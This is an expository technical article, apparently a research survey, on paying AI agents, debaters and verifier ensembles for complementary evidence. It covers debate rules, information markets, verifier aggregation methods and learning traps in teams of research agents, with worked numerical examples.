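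| Per change | Wrong | 0 | +50 | 0 |
| Per change | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final verdict | Wrong | +50 | +50 | −50 |
| Final verdict | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Alice says nothing, nobody earns anything under either rule. Posting the order earns her 25 points on average when the operator pays on the final verdict, and nothing when the operator pays per change. Under payment per change, any remark that moves the judge by one point earns her more than the order does. Payment on the final verdict works like a shared reward for one side of the debate. The operator can make the game zero-sum again by halving Alice's and Bob's payments, and Alice still has a reason to post.

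But the final verdict motivates Alice only because this judge is naive. A judge who knows that Bob has the record would take his silence as proof that the delivery was right and move to 0%. If Alice posted the order, she would then gain 50 points half the time and lose 50 points the other half, averaging zero.

This follows from what a debate rewards. A proper scoring rule rewards accuracy, which more evidence improves on average. A debate instead rewards each debater for moving the judge toward its side, and if the judge interprets evidence correctly, new evidence doesn't shift the judge's belief in either direction on average. So a debater that must defend a fixed side and doesn't know which side its fact will support gains nothing on average by revealing it.

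### Rules that make silence costly

The judge can do better by announcing in advance how it will treat silence. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies judges who commit to a rule that says who wins, or with what probability, for every pair of arguments the two debaters might make. The arguments are verifiable, meaning that the true state of the world limits what each debater can say. Both debaters submit their arguments at the same time, and each only wants to win.

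Their framework allows a perfect rule for the connector case when the two facts belong to opponents. Suppose Alice has the order and argues that the delivery was wrong, while Bob has the delivery record and argues that it was right. The judge announces the following rule:

- If both submit their facts, the judge compares them and the debater who is right wins.
- If only one submits a fact, that debater wins.
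- If neither does, the judge flips a coin.

Each debater does best to submit its fact whatever the other does, so the judge always learns the answer.

By the same calculation, this rule also gives the agents a reason to look up their facts. Suppose the winner gets 1, the loser gets nothing, and each lookup reduces an agent's payoff by 0.3. Looking up her fact raises Alice's chance of winning from zero to a half if Bob looks up his, and from a half to one if he doesn't. Either way, she gains 0.5 in expected reward, which is more than the 0.3 she loses, so it is no longer an equilibrium for nobody to look. It remains an equilibrium under both leave-one-out credit and a shared reward, and leave-one-out credit also requires twice the total reward.

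The contest gives the agents a reason to collude. Each nets 0.2 on average if both look, but would get 0.5 if they could agree not to, and the operator would then get a result no better than a coin flip. The judge also has to recognize which facts are relevant, or an agent could avoid the penalty for silence by submitting any document.

Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. Calculating how often a given rule picks the wrong winner is much easier. They also show that the best rule has a low error rate when the side that should win has many more arguments available.

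In their main example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have tended to go with higher or lower productivity. There are 40 relevant historical cases, of which 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Both economists can supply four, but the first can choose from 35,960 sets and the second from only 70.

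The politician can exploit this by marking some of the possible sets at random in advance. An economist who submits a marked set beats one who doesn't, and if both submit marked sets, the politician looks up the winner in a random table drawn up beforehand. The better-supported economist has far more marked sets to choose from and can usually find one that beats everything the other could submit. If each economist knows which cases the other can use, the right economist wins more than 99.99% of the time.

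If they don't know this, the politician can rank all the sets at random and choose whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The wrong economist then wins with probability 70/(35,960 + 70), or about 0.2%. More generally, the ranking rule's error is roughly proportional to the number of arguments available to the wrong side divided by the number available to the right side. Heckett and Conitzer construct a case in which no rule can do much better without shared knowledge.

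Both random rules measure how many arguments a side has, which can be misleading when evidence is complementary, because one side may have a single conclusive pair of documents while the other has dozens of weak arguments. The rule for the connector case avoids this problem by accounting for what the two facts mean together, but the judge has to know their combined meaning in advance. Heckett and Conitzer leave debates among three or more agents to future research.

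### Paying for a changed mind

Other proposals reward an agent for moving a belief instead of winning an argument. Evan Hubinger described one in 2020 in *AI safety via market making*. One model predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the adversary, then writes something meant to move the human's view as far as possible from that prediction. The models repeat these steps until the predictions settle, ideally on a view that no further argument would change.

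An adversary that has both the order and the delivery record can post them in one message and earn the full reward. If two adversaries have one fact each, the one that posts the order first earns nothing, because the order alone doesn't change the prediction. The one that then posts the delivery record earns the full reward, and the first adversary gets no credit afterward. The process may also end before the record is posted, because a prediction that stays at 50% after the first fact looks like one that has settled.

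Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version. One copy of a model played the "market maker", which stated a probability and its reasons, and another copy played the "trader", which tried to change that probability as much as possible. The exchange ended after ten judgments or when the last three were within 20 percentage points of each other.

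This stopping rule would end the process too early for some complements. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd number of three fair bits equal 1, and the trader reveals one bit at a time. The first three judgments would all be 50%, so the process would stop just before the bit that settles the question.

Gho and colleagues didn't test such a case, since neither model had private evidence. They ran 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The change in accuracy from the market maker's first answer ranged from a loss of 3.5 percentage points to a gain of 20. The Qwen family gained an average of 6 to 10 points on each set, while the GPT family's average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7.

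Some of these gains may come just from the extra computation. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) compares debates with other ways to use several model calls. In data from a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a majority vote on the five agents' answers before they debated was right 74.7% of the time. Gho and colleagues compared their method only with a single first answer and with debate. They also assigned the models' roles through prompts and didn't train them on rewards, so their results are weak evidence of how agents would respond to rewards for a changed mind.

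### Valuing evidence in the light of later evidence

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) proposes revaluing information when more arrives. It starts from a problem with paying for evidence as soon as the buyer has read it. Suppose an event has a 10% probability, a striking claim raises this to 40%, and further context lowers it to 20%. A seller who knows both the claim and the context earns more by revealing only the claim.

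In the "marginal value mechanism", AI agents take turns adding information, and the operator records the decision it would make after each addition. At the end, the operator uses everything it has learned to estimate how much each change of decision was worth. It pays that amount, minus the price of the information, to the agent that caused the change.

This works well for misleading evidence. Under the log score, the claim looks worth 0.449 bits when it first appears. Judged with the context included, the change from 10% to 40% lowered the operator's score by 0.068 bits on average, and the change from 40% to 20% raised it by 0.132 bits. The agent that supplied the claim therefore loses money, and the agent that corrected it earns some.

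Revaluing changes of decision doesn't help with the XOR pair, because the order left the forecast at 50% and so changed no decision. The agent that supplied the order earns nothing, even after the delivery record has made the order essential, and the agent with the record earns the whole bit. To credit the order, the operator would have to compare the final forecast with what it would have been without the order, as in leave-one-out credit.

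Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh avoid this problem by assuming that all the agents are copies of one model with the same information, so the first agent can supply the order and the record together. They prove that, in equilibrium, the first agent supplies information that no later agent can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. This result doesn't cover agents that each hold a different piece of the evidence.

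Even when the agents are identical, a true claim can fail because defending it requires expensive additional evidence. In one example from the paper, a cheap piece of information points to the right decision, a second cheap piece seems to refute it, and a third would answer the refutation. The third piece costs 100, but the right decision is worth only 1, so no agent would pay for it. The first agent therefore expects to lose the exchange and doesn't reveal the first piece.

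Their other mechanism, the Recursive Inspection Protocol, is better suited to complements. Sellers offer pieces of information at stated prices, and a language model reads the offers and chooses which to buy for the buyer. It can call other models to buy information that helps it choose. Because it chooses among sets of offers, it can recognize that the order and the delivery record are valuable together even though neither is worth buying alone.

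The protocol also lets the buyer keep all the information it has bought until the final decision. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a buyer choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another the fact that rice is unhealthy. A third piece of information, that boiling removes the toxins, is offered to help the buyer decide which of those facts to buy. If the buyer forgot it afterwards, its best choice would be rice, but because the buyer keeps it, it can choose boiled legumes.

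The sellers still have to divide the value through their prices. If the answer in the connector case is worth $100 and each seller asks $60, the buyer is better off buying neither fact, because the pair costs $120. If both ask $100, neither can make the sale happen by cutting its own price unless it gives its fact away. By this calculation, the sale can fail even though the buyer knows exactly what the evidence is worth.

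### Agents that don't share even when they have no reason to hide

Poor rewards aren't the only reason agents fail to combine their evidence. In the hidden-profile tasks of Li and colleagues, the shared facts favor a wrong option. The agents all try to reach the same correct decision, and none would gain from withholding evidence, yet the groups did far worse than single agents that had all the facts.

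The benchmark, HiddenBench, includes tasks from earlier studies of people, scenarios written for the benchmark, and automatically generated tasks. The agents take turns speaking before they decide, and nobody tells them that others have different information. Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to this unseen difference in information, which agents fail to recognize or act on. Larger models and better reasoners weren't reliably better at pooling their evidence.

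Groups of people have a similar weakness. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a meta-analysis finding that groups spend much more time discussing information everyone has than information only one member has. In a hidden profile, such a discussion can make the group more confident in the wrong answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used hidden profiles to test whether debate helps when agents have different evidence. If all the agents have the same evidence, their messages can't add information about the answer, although discussion may still help them reason. On exam questions that every agent could read in full, debate scored 1.5 percentage points below a vote among independent answers that used the same number of tokens.

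Debate had a better chance to help on the hidden-profile tasks, since the agents had different evidence. It beat a vote that used less computation, but scored below a placebo whose content didn't match the task and below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Such a low score would be expected if the agents relied on the misleading shared facts and the private ones had little influence.

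More rounds of discussion don't necessarily improve accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyzes a simple model in which each round corrects a fixed share of the agents that are wrong and misleads a fixed share of those that are right. If these shares are 20% and 30%, accuracy moves toward 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, wherever it started. A group that starts above 40% therefore becomes less accurate with each round. The model assumes that the two shares stay the same however many agents are right, which is unlikely to be exactly true of real discussions.

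Babu and colleagues try to improve the discussion by controlling it. After each message, their system asks every agent how likely it thinks each option is. It then estimates how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree, whether the last message added new evidence or repeated old points, and whether the group is becoming confident too early. Based on this, a controller chooses one of four requests:

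- challenge the leading answer
- explain a disagreement
- provide a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned
- share evidence after having said little so far

The first two requests go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least.

In tests with 12 models, this improved accuracy over both fixed turns and free discussion, with less communication. It sometimes beat groups in which every agent had all the evidence. Since the agents' rewards didn't change, these results are good evidence that better questions can recover some of the information that agents otherwise fail to share.

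The method may be less effective for an XOR pair. The agent with the customer's order reports 50%, like everyone else, so the controller has no disagreement to ask about. If the controller asks for a fact that supports or eliminates an option, the order doesn't qualify, because it does neither on its own. The agent may still get a turn because it has said little. But if it posts the order, the group's uncertainty stays the same, and the system may score the message no higher than an irrelevant one.

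The system judges each request by its immediate effect. It tries out the possible requests, compares the resulting states of the discussion, and can replace the controller's choice with a better one. Babu and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee that the chosen request is usually close to the best available by this measure. The guarantee covers only the next step, not the accuracy of the final answer, so the system can still rate a fact as worthless when it would become useful two messages later.

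These experiments provide a baseline for agents that have no reason to compete. Galanis's traders had individual payoffs, but they concealed facts even when they had nothing to gain by it, so incentives alone can't explain their behavior. To isolate the effect of rewards, researchers could give the same models the same hidden-profile tasks and change only the reward, for example from a shared reward to a reward for each change in the judge's belief. They would also need to tell some groups that each member has different evidence. If those groups disclosed their facts under the shared reward but not under the per-change reward, the change in reward would be the likely cause.

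## Ensembles of verifier models

The judge in a debate can be a model, and an operator can use several at once. A verifier is a model that scores an answer, with either a number or a yes or no. Some verifiers are reward models, which developers train on people's preferences, and others are ordinary language models instructed to judge. A common use is best-of-N selection, in which one model writes N answers and the system returns the one the verifiers score highest.

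Verifiers in an ensemble can all cast noisy votes on the same question, such as whether the final answer is right. Or each can check a different part of a solution that is correct only if every part passes. The votes tend to be substitutes and the checks complements, though this again depends on the decision.

### Two checks that must both pass

Suppose a solution has two halves, each with an independent 50% chance of being sound, and is correct only if both are. Two verifiers check a different half each and never make mistakes. This is the same as the AND pair, with a correct solution in place of an outage. The operator accepts or rejects the solution and wants to be right as often as possible.

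With no verifier, the operator rejects everything and is right 3/4 of the time. With one verifier, a flaw is found half the time, and the operator correctly rejects the solution. The other half of the time, the solution has an even chance of being correct, so either verdict has a 1/2 chance of being right. The operator is therefore right 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 of the time, the same as with no verifier. With both verifiers, the operator is always right.

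| Measure | No verifier | One verifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Value under the log score | 0 bits | 0.311 bits | 0.811 bits |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| Best of 16 answers is correct | 25% | 50% | 99% |

A verifier worth 0.311 bits under the log score is therefore worth nothing alone when the operator counts correct verdicts, so by that measure the AND pair behaves like an XOR pair. Leave-one-out credit gives each verifier the full 25 percentage points, the Shapley value gives each 12.5, and rewarding solo value gives each nothing.

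The result depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. One verifier alone is worthless if accepting a flawed solution is at least as bad as rejecting a correct one. If accepting a flawed solution is at most half as bad, the two verifiers are substitutes. This is why the AND pair's signals were substitutes in the earlier decision about starting a job on two servers, where wrongly predicting an outage was a third as bad as wrongly ruling one out.

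### Dropping verifiers that look useless alone

An operator who ranks verifiers by solo accuracy can't tell either of these two from a verifier that rejects everything, since all three are right 75% of the time. But balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of flawed ones rejected, is 83% for a verifier that checks one half and 50% for one that rejects everything.

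Suppose the operator can use only two verifiers, and the pool also contains two generalists. Each generalist judges the whole solution and is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Choosing the two verifiers with the highest solo accuracy gives two generalists, who together reach 88%. Greedy forward selection, which adds whichever verifier helps most at each step, picks a generalist and then a half-checker, and reaches 90%. The two half-checkers together would reach 100%. If the pool contained only the half-checkers, greedy selection would stop before choosing either, because neither improves the verdict alone. Starting from the full set and dropping one verifier at a time, only when doing so doesn't reduce accuracy, would keep both.

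Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, construct a harder case in which four models propose answers and a "summarizer" model reads the proposals and gives the final answer. Two of the proposers each match the truth 80% of the time. The other two proposers' answers carry no information about the truth, separately or together, but the truth is the XOR of their answers and a private signal that the summarizer has. The summarizer is always right with those two, and right at most 90% of the time with any other pair. Selecting proposers by accuracy, by shared information with the truth or by disagreement with each other always gives the wrong pair.

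One remedy is to judge candidates as members of a team. The k-greedy method, for example, puts each candidate in a random team of the final size and measures how much accuracy changes when the candidate replaces another member. In the example with two half-checkers and two generalists, a half-checker raises accuracy by 4 points on average and a generalist lowers it by 4, so the method finds the best pair. It can be less effective in a large pool, because a random team seldom contains the right partner. With 40 candidates and teams of five, a candidate's team includes a given partner about a tenth of the time.

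Another method, model-first greedy, tests each addition to the team with the real summarizer. It ranked among the top two methods in five of six experiments with teams of five. On competition mathematics, it reached 65.4%, compared with 37.7% for the five most accurate proposers. Giving the summarizer all 40 proposals worked about as well, at 65.8%, so the main benefit there was a smaller team.

### Independent votes on the same question

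Selection is easier when verifiers judge the same thing and their errors are independent given the truth. Like the two sensors, such verifiers are weak substitutes under the log score, and the proof is short. Let E be whether the answer is correct, and let A and B be two verdicts. Once A is known, B adds

H(B | A) − H(B | A, E).

If the errors are independent given the truth, A gives no further information about B once E is known, so the second term equals H(B | E). The first term is at most H(B), because knowing A cannot increase the average uncertainty about B. So B adds at most H(B) − H(B | E), which is B's value alone. The shortfall equals the information the two verdicts share.

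This argument does not apply to two verifiers that each check half of a solution, because their verdicts are not independent given whether the solution is correct. If a solution is flawed and its first half is sound, the second half must contain the flaw.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that, for yes-or-no questions when both answers are equally likely, picking the most accurate models is optimal if their errors are independent. Dependent errors can make a second verifier worth less or more than it would be with independent errors. The table shows three kinds of dependence between verifiers that are each right 70% of the time, when correct and incorrect answers are equally common.

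| Errors | Value of one | Value of two | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always coincide | 0.119 bits | 0.119 bits | 70% |
| Independent | 0.119 bits | 0.219 bits | 78% |
| Never coincide | 0.119 bits | 0.400 bits | 100% |

Verifiers that vote on the same question are still complements if their errors never coincide, because when two of them agree, both must be right.

Independent votes can also become complements when the measure is the share of right verdicts, as the two inspectors' reports did under the quadratic rule. Suppose only 10% of proposed answers to a hard problem are correct, and each verifier is right 80% of the time. After one approval, the answer is still more likely wrong than right, so the operator rejects it and gets 90% of verdicts right, the same as with no verifier. Two approvals raise the chance that the answer is correct to 64%. Accepting only answers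 that both verifiers approve makes 92.8% of verdicts right, so the second verifier adds 2.8 percentage points even though the first added nothing.

Anunrojwong finds something similar for estimates on a continuous scale. Suppose several models estimate a program's running time, and each estimate is the true time plus independent noise, with the true time and the noise both normally distributed. Precision is one divided by the variance, and each estimate adds its own precision to the total. Under a family of scoring rules with a parameter α, a forecast's value is proportional to its precision raised to the power (α − 1)/2. The quadratic rule has α = 2, and the log score is the limit as α approaches 1.

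If the prior has precision 1 and each estimate adds 1, total precision rises from 1 to 2 to 3. Under the quadratic rule, the first estimate adds 0.41 in value and the second adds 0.32. With α = 3, each adds 1. With α = 5, the first adds 3 and the second adds 5, so the estimates are complements. Anunrojwong describes such estimates as complements under a wide range of standard decision problems, but in this family they are complements only from α = 3 upward. Under the log and quadratic rules, the most common, they are substitutes.

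### Combining scores without losing evidence

A good set of verifiers doesn't help if the method that combines their scores discards the evidence. Suppose one verifier checks whether a function returns metres or feet, another checks which unit the rest of the program expects, and the program works only if the two units match. This is an XOR pair, so each verifier outputs 50%, and averaging or multiplying their scores returns 50% again, as in Qian's experiment.

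Combining scores does less harm when each verifier checks only half of the solution. If both halves are sound, each verifier gives the solution a 50% chance of being correct, so the average is 50% even though the solution is certainly correct. Multiplying the evidence as if the verifiers' errors were independent gives 75%, as with the two servers. Both numbers are too low, but each is the highest score its method can give any solution, so best-of-N selection still picks a correct answer. The operator is misled only if they treat the score as a true probability.

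Majority votes are riskier because a flawed solution with three parts can pass two checks and win. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) show a related problem in *Multi-Agent Verification*, where five verifiers checked different aspects of an incorrect solution to a mathematics question. The verifier assigned to unit conversions found no units and approved, and its approval counted as a vote for the whole solution even though it covered only units. Three of the others caught the error, so the majority was still right.

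Requiring every check to pass avoids this, but then a false alarm from any one verifier is enough to reject correct work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tests prompts that specialize in finding errors and reports that they wrongly reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. If three checks each had that error rate independently, only about a quarter of correct proofs would pass all three.

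A combiner has to consider the verdicts together to keep complementary evidence. The simplest such combiner is a table that lists the right decision for every pattern of verdicts. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted scores, can represent the AND pair but not the XOR pair, unless the designer adds terms for combinations of verdicts. The same limit separates securities whose prices must reveal the truth from those whose prices can settle without revealing it. A language model that reads the verifiers' reasons could handle both pairs if the reasons mention the units.

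More complex combiners need more data. Ten yes-or-no verifiers can produce 1,024 patterns of answers, and most will be rare. When Turkmen and colleagues used a table of these patterns on general-knowledge questions, the error rate was 14.1% with six models but about 17.1% with all thirteen. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a trained combiner of nine verifier scores chose correctly 52.3% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the best single verifier.

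### Gains over the best single verifier

Lifshitz and colleagues gave each verifier an equal vote. For each subject, they chose the set of verifiers that did best together on practice questions, so verifiers that complement each other could be kept. They then used the votes to select among 16 answers from each of eight models on four benchmarks. Voting did better than a single reward model in 21 of the 32 comparisons, tied in 5 and did worse in 6. However, these comparisons used one particular reward model, not the best verifier in the ensemble.

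*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that gives better verifiers more weight. Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree, discards the poor ones, and combines the remaining verdicts as if their errors were independent given the truth. With enough labelled data, weighting can beat plain averaging by up to 11.2 points.

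*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines verifiers without using any labelled answers. The method first adjusts each verifier's cut-off between approval and rejection so that the verdicts in any group of three look as independent as possible, given whether the answer is correct. It then estimates the verifiers' accuracies and uses them to fit a weighted combination. An older method that assumes full independence did worse than plain averaging in 7 of 10 tests, which suggests that the assumption often fails for real verifiers.

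The table gives the percentage of questions on which each method selected a correct answer. Lee and colleagues identified the best single verifier with hindsight.

| Benchmark | Random choice | Best single verifier | Plain average | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.3 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| GPQA, smaller answering model | 28.3 | 41.9 | 37.8 | 47.1 | 40.5 |
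| Humanity's Last Exam (subset) | 52.1 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 54.3 |
| IMO Shortlist (mathematics) | 53.3 | 59.7 | 63.8 | 62.1 | 63.8 |

The verifiers were similar in strength and made nearly independent errors on the IMO questions, so plain averaging was hard to beat. On Humanity's Last Exam, averaging did worse than choosing at random.

None of these gains shows that the verifiers are complements in the sense used here, because two substitutes also beat one. Two verifiers are complements if the second raises accuracy more when added to the first than when used alone. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls two signals complementary because adding a measure of the model's uncertainty to a verifier of its reasoning steps raised accuracy from 54.5% to 56.1%. But if the uncertainty measure alone raises accuracy by more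 than 1.6 points over the 43.2% baseline with neither signal, the two are substitutes.

Weaver and FUSE could also lose complementary verifiers, since both are designed to remove weak verifiers before combining the rest. FUSE drops verifiers whose balanced accuracy looks no better than chance. This test would keep half-checkers but remove the two verifiers that read the units.

### Correlated errors

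Adding verifiers helps little if they fail on the same questions. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) makes this point about ensembles like that of Lifshitz and colleagues, whose members are all language models. Turkmen and colleagues calculate the limit for models that share a hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the question. If each model is right with probability a and the hidden scores that determine their errors have correlation ρ, even an infinite ensemble errs with probability

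Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They measured an average correlation of 0.55 among 12 models on medical questions. At that level, infinitely many models that are each 80% accurate would still be wrong about 13% of the time. Choosing five models for the information they add to one another gave an error rate of 16.3%, against 17.0% for the five most accurate. The second approach mostly picked models from one company.

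Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found even stronger dependence in a study from June 2026. Ten copies of a small Llama model traded in a market with the log score on questions that invite common misconceptions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70. By the formula

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

the ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a gap well within the margin of error. Markets with 5 to 40 agents did about equally well.

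Much of the correlation came from preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favor the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Mixing models from different families lowered it to 0.40. Giving the agents different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

Correlations between verifiers' errors can reveal some cases where their evidence is complementary. If two verifiers each check half of a solution and approve whenever that half is sound, they never err on the same solution, and their errors have a correlation of −1/3. But if each verifier sees only one unit, it can only guess whether the program works, and independent guesses have uncorrelated errors whether or not the evidence is complementary.

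The market wouldn't pay those two verifiers either. An agent bets only if its confidence in an answer exceeds the current price, so a verifier that is 50% confident when the price is 50% doesn't bet and earns nothing. Since winnings carry over to later questions, agents that are accurate on their own also gain more influence over time.

### What WALLA pays

Luo and colleagues designed a payment rule for models with different owners. In WALLA, which Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, published in July 2026, each model submits a forecast and a wager. The wagers serve as weights when the operator combines the forecasts. A model that wagers w receives

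w × (s − b − c × w),

where s is its own score, b is a baseline from the other models' forecasts and c is a constant that discourages large wagers. In one version, b is the weighted average of the others' scores, and in another it is the score of their combined forecast.

Honest forecasting is always optimal, because a model can't influence its own baseline. If it estimates that it will beat the baseline by A on average, its best wager is A/(2c), which gives an expected reward of A²/(4c). If it estimates that it won't beat the baseline, its best wager is zero, so it receives no reward and has no weight in the result.

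WALLA compares a model's forecast with the others' forecasts instead of measuring what the model adds to them, so it doesn't assign leave-one-out credit, even though its baseline leaves the model out. The two verifiers that read the units both forecast 50%, so neither has an advantage and both wager zero.

The case of the half-checkers shows a subtler failure. Suppose the score follows the quadratic rule, with a maximum of 1. With two verifiers, each one's baseline is the other's score.

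- A verifier that finds a flaw forecasts 0% and scores 1. It expects the other to score 0.875, so it wagers.
- A verifier that finds its half sound forecasts 50% and scores 0.75. It again expects the other to score 0.875, so it doesn't.

WALLA therefore rewards finding flaws but not confirming that a half is sound. When the whole solution is correct, neither verifier has an incentive to wager, and any weighted average of their forecasts is 50%.

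Luo and colleagues report that WALLA predicts as well as methods in which a central operator sees inside every model. In one experiment, they gave a relevant medical abstract to one copy of a model and nothing to the others. This tests whether the informed copy wagers more, which WALLA rewards, but not whether WALLA would reward two copies that each had half the evidence.

### Shapley scores for ensemble members

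The Shapley value might seem to solve this problem, since it credits members for what they add to groups. *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games* (Rozemberczki and Sarkar, 2021) uses it to score the members of an ensemble that averages their probabilities. For each labelled example, a member contributes the probability it gave to the true label, divided by the size of the full ensemble. A group is worth 1 if its members' contributions add up to at least a set threshold, and 0 otherwise. A member's Shapley value is the chance that it brings the total up to the threshold when members join in random order.

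Their algorithm, Troupe, approximates these values and averages them over many examples. In tests on classifying social networks, the averages helped select small, accurate ensembles and were low for models that the researchers had made adversarial.

The scores depend only on the probabilities that members report. A verifier that knows one of the two units gets the same score as one that knows nothing, because both always report 50%. The Shapley value divides whatever value the designer defines, and here the designer defined it using the average of the reports, which doesn't preserve the evidence.

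Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring each group's value as the accuracy of a summarizer that reads its members' answers. On competition mathematics, choosing the five proposers with the highest estimated Shapley values gave lower accuracy than model-first greedy and took 64,000 summarizer calls instead of 16,000. The estimates were rough because they used only 20 questions for each sampled group. Even with exact values, the five highest-ranked proposers may not work well together, because a Shapley value averages a proposer's contribution across many groups. Several of the five may be interchangeable, or may lack the partners that made them valuable.

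## Teams of research agents

The operator of an ensemble tells each verifier what to check, but research agents often decide for themselves what to investigate and when to share a result. A payment rule for research agents therefore also determines which evidence they look for.

Suppose a team is testing a hypothesis and initially gives it a 50% chance of being true. Experiments A and B form an XOR pair, so their results settle the question only together. Experiment C gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the team can repeat it with independent errors. Agents take turns running one experiment each and publishing the result. The operator pays each agent for how much its result immediately improves the forecast.

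The first agent expects 0.119 bits from C and nothing from A or B, so it runs C. The second expects 0.100 bits from running C again. However many results from C the team has, each agent still expects nothing from A or B, so every agent runs C. The team needs about 15 runs on average to become 99% sure, while running A and B would have made it certain in two runs. Giving each agent a single turn, which prevents strategic delay, doesn't help here because no agent is hiding anything.

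### Learning traps

*Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu, 2020) analyzes this problem for a long sequence of researchers who estimate an unknown quantity ω, such as the typical dopamine level of people with Parkinson's disease. Each researcher takes the one measurement on a list that most reduces uncertainty about ω right away, then publishes the result. Some measurements have a persistent bias. For example, a dopamine sensor may also respond to other chemicals in the brain.

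Their main example has three measurements:

- X₁ = 3ω + b + noise, a sensitive method with an unknown bias b
- X₂ = b + noise, a study of the bias itself
- X₃ = ω + noise, a less sensitive method with no bias

The noise has variance 1 and is drawn anew each time, while b stays the same. At the start, ω and b are independent. X₃ adds 1 to the precision (inverse variance) of the estimate of ω. X₁ adds 9/(1 + Var(b)), and X₂ adds nothing on its own.

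If the variance of b is more than 8, the first researcher therefore chooses X₃. That result contains no information about b, so the second researcher faces the same choice, and everyone uses X₃ forever. If the researchers alternated between X₁ and X₂, they could subtract the bias. Each pair of results would add about 4.5 to the precision, or 2.25 per researcher, which is more than twice what X₃ adds. Liang and Mu call getting stuck on X₃ a learning trap.

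The researchers stay in this trap whatever results they get, because the precision depends only on which measurements they have made. A different scoring rule wouldn't get them out either, because in this model a lower variance is better for every decision that depends on ω.

Whether a trap can occur depends on whether researchers can learn ω without learning all the biases. Liang and Mu call a set of sources complementary if unlimited observations from it would reveal ω and no smaller subset would. In the example, {X₁, X₂} and {X₃} are both complementary, and the unknowns are ω and b. If every complementary set has as many sources as there are unknowns, researchers who learn ω also learn all the biases. They then know how good every source is and use the best set in the long run. If some complementary set has fewer sources than there are unknowns, researchers can learn ω while staying ignorant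 of some bias. Under a mild technical condition, every such set that isn't the best one is a trap for some starting beliefs.

A worse tool can therefore speed up learning. If X₃ had the same bias as X₁, so that it measured ω + b, no single method would be enough. The researchers would have to deal with b and would end up using X₁ and X₂.

Learning in a trap can be arbitrarily slower than under the best plan. The researchers still eventually learn ω if it never changes, but if it drifts, their estimates can stay poor permanently.

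*All Substitution Is Local* (2026) attributes these traps to decision boundaries, the beliefs at which the best decision changes. On this account, a source is complementary when none of its possible results would move the belief across a boundary. This fits accept-or-reject decisions well, such as those where checking half of a solution never changed the verdict. It fits less naturally with the dopamine example, where an estimate can improve by any amount. There, a study of the bias looks worthless only because b has no connection to ω until someone uses X₁.

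### Getting researchers out of a trap

Liang and Mu compare three remedies, of which better instruments are the least reliable. Giving every researcher several readings from the chosen source instead of one frees the researchers in some cases, but every set that could be a trap before can still be one. In the dopamine example, the extra readings make matters worse. With ten readings per turn, X₃ becomes ten times as informative, while the bias still limits how informative X₁ can be. By this calculation, a variance of 0.8 in b is enough to create the trap, instead of 8.

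Another remedy is to judge researchers on several results together. Suppose the variance of b is 100 and each researcher makes two measurements. Using X₃ twice adds 2 to the precision, while using X₁ and X₂ once each adds 4.5, so even a short-sighted researcher picks X₁ and X₂. Large enough batches always lead to efficient learning in the long run, but the size needed depends on the details of the sources, and the number of sources and unknowns is not enough to put an upper limit on it.

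A funder can also pay for research on the biases and publish the results. One study of b lowers its variance from 100 to just under 1. X₁ then adds 4.5 to the precision, so the next researcher chooses it over X₃. In general, if the best set has k sources, k − 1 sufficiently precise studies are enough, but the funder must know which set is best and how the sources are related. A funder who doesn't know this can pay for precise studies of every bias.

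An operator of AI agents could delay payment, for example by pairing the agents and rewarding both for the precision of the estimate after the second one's turn. If the first agent studies the bias, the second does best to use X₁, and the gain is 4.5. If the first uses X₃, the second does best to also use X₃, and the gain is only 2. Pairs are enough here, though other cases could need larger groups. A slight concern for the future is not enough in general, because Liang and Mu's results also hold for researchers who look ahead a little.

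### Choosing experiments under a budget

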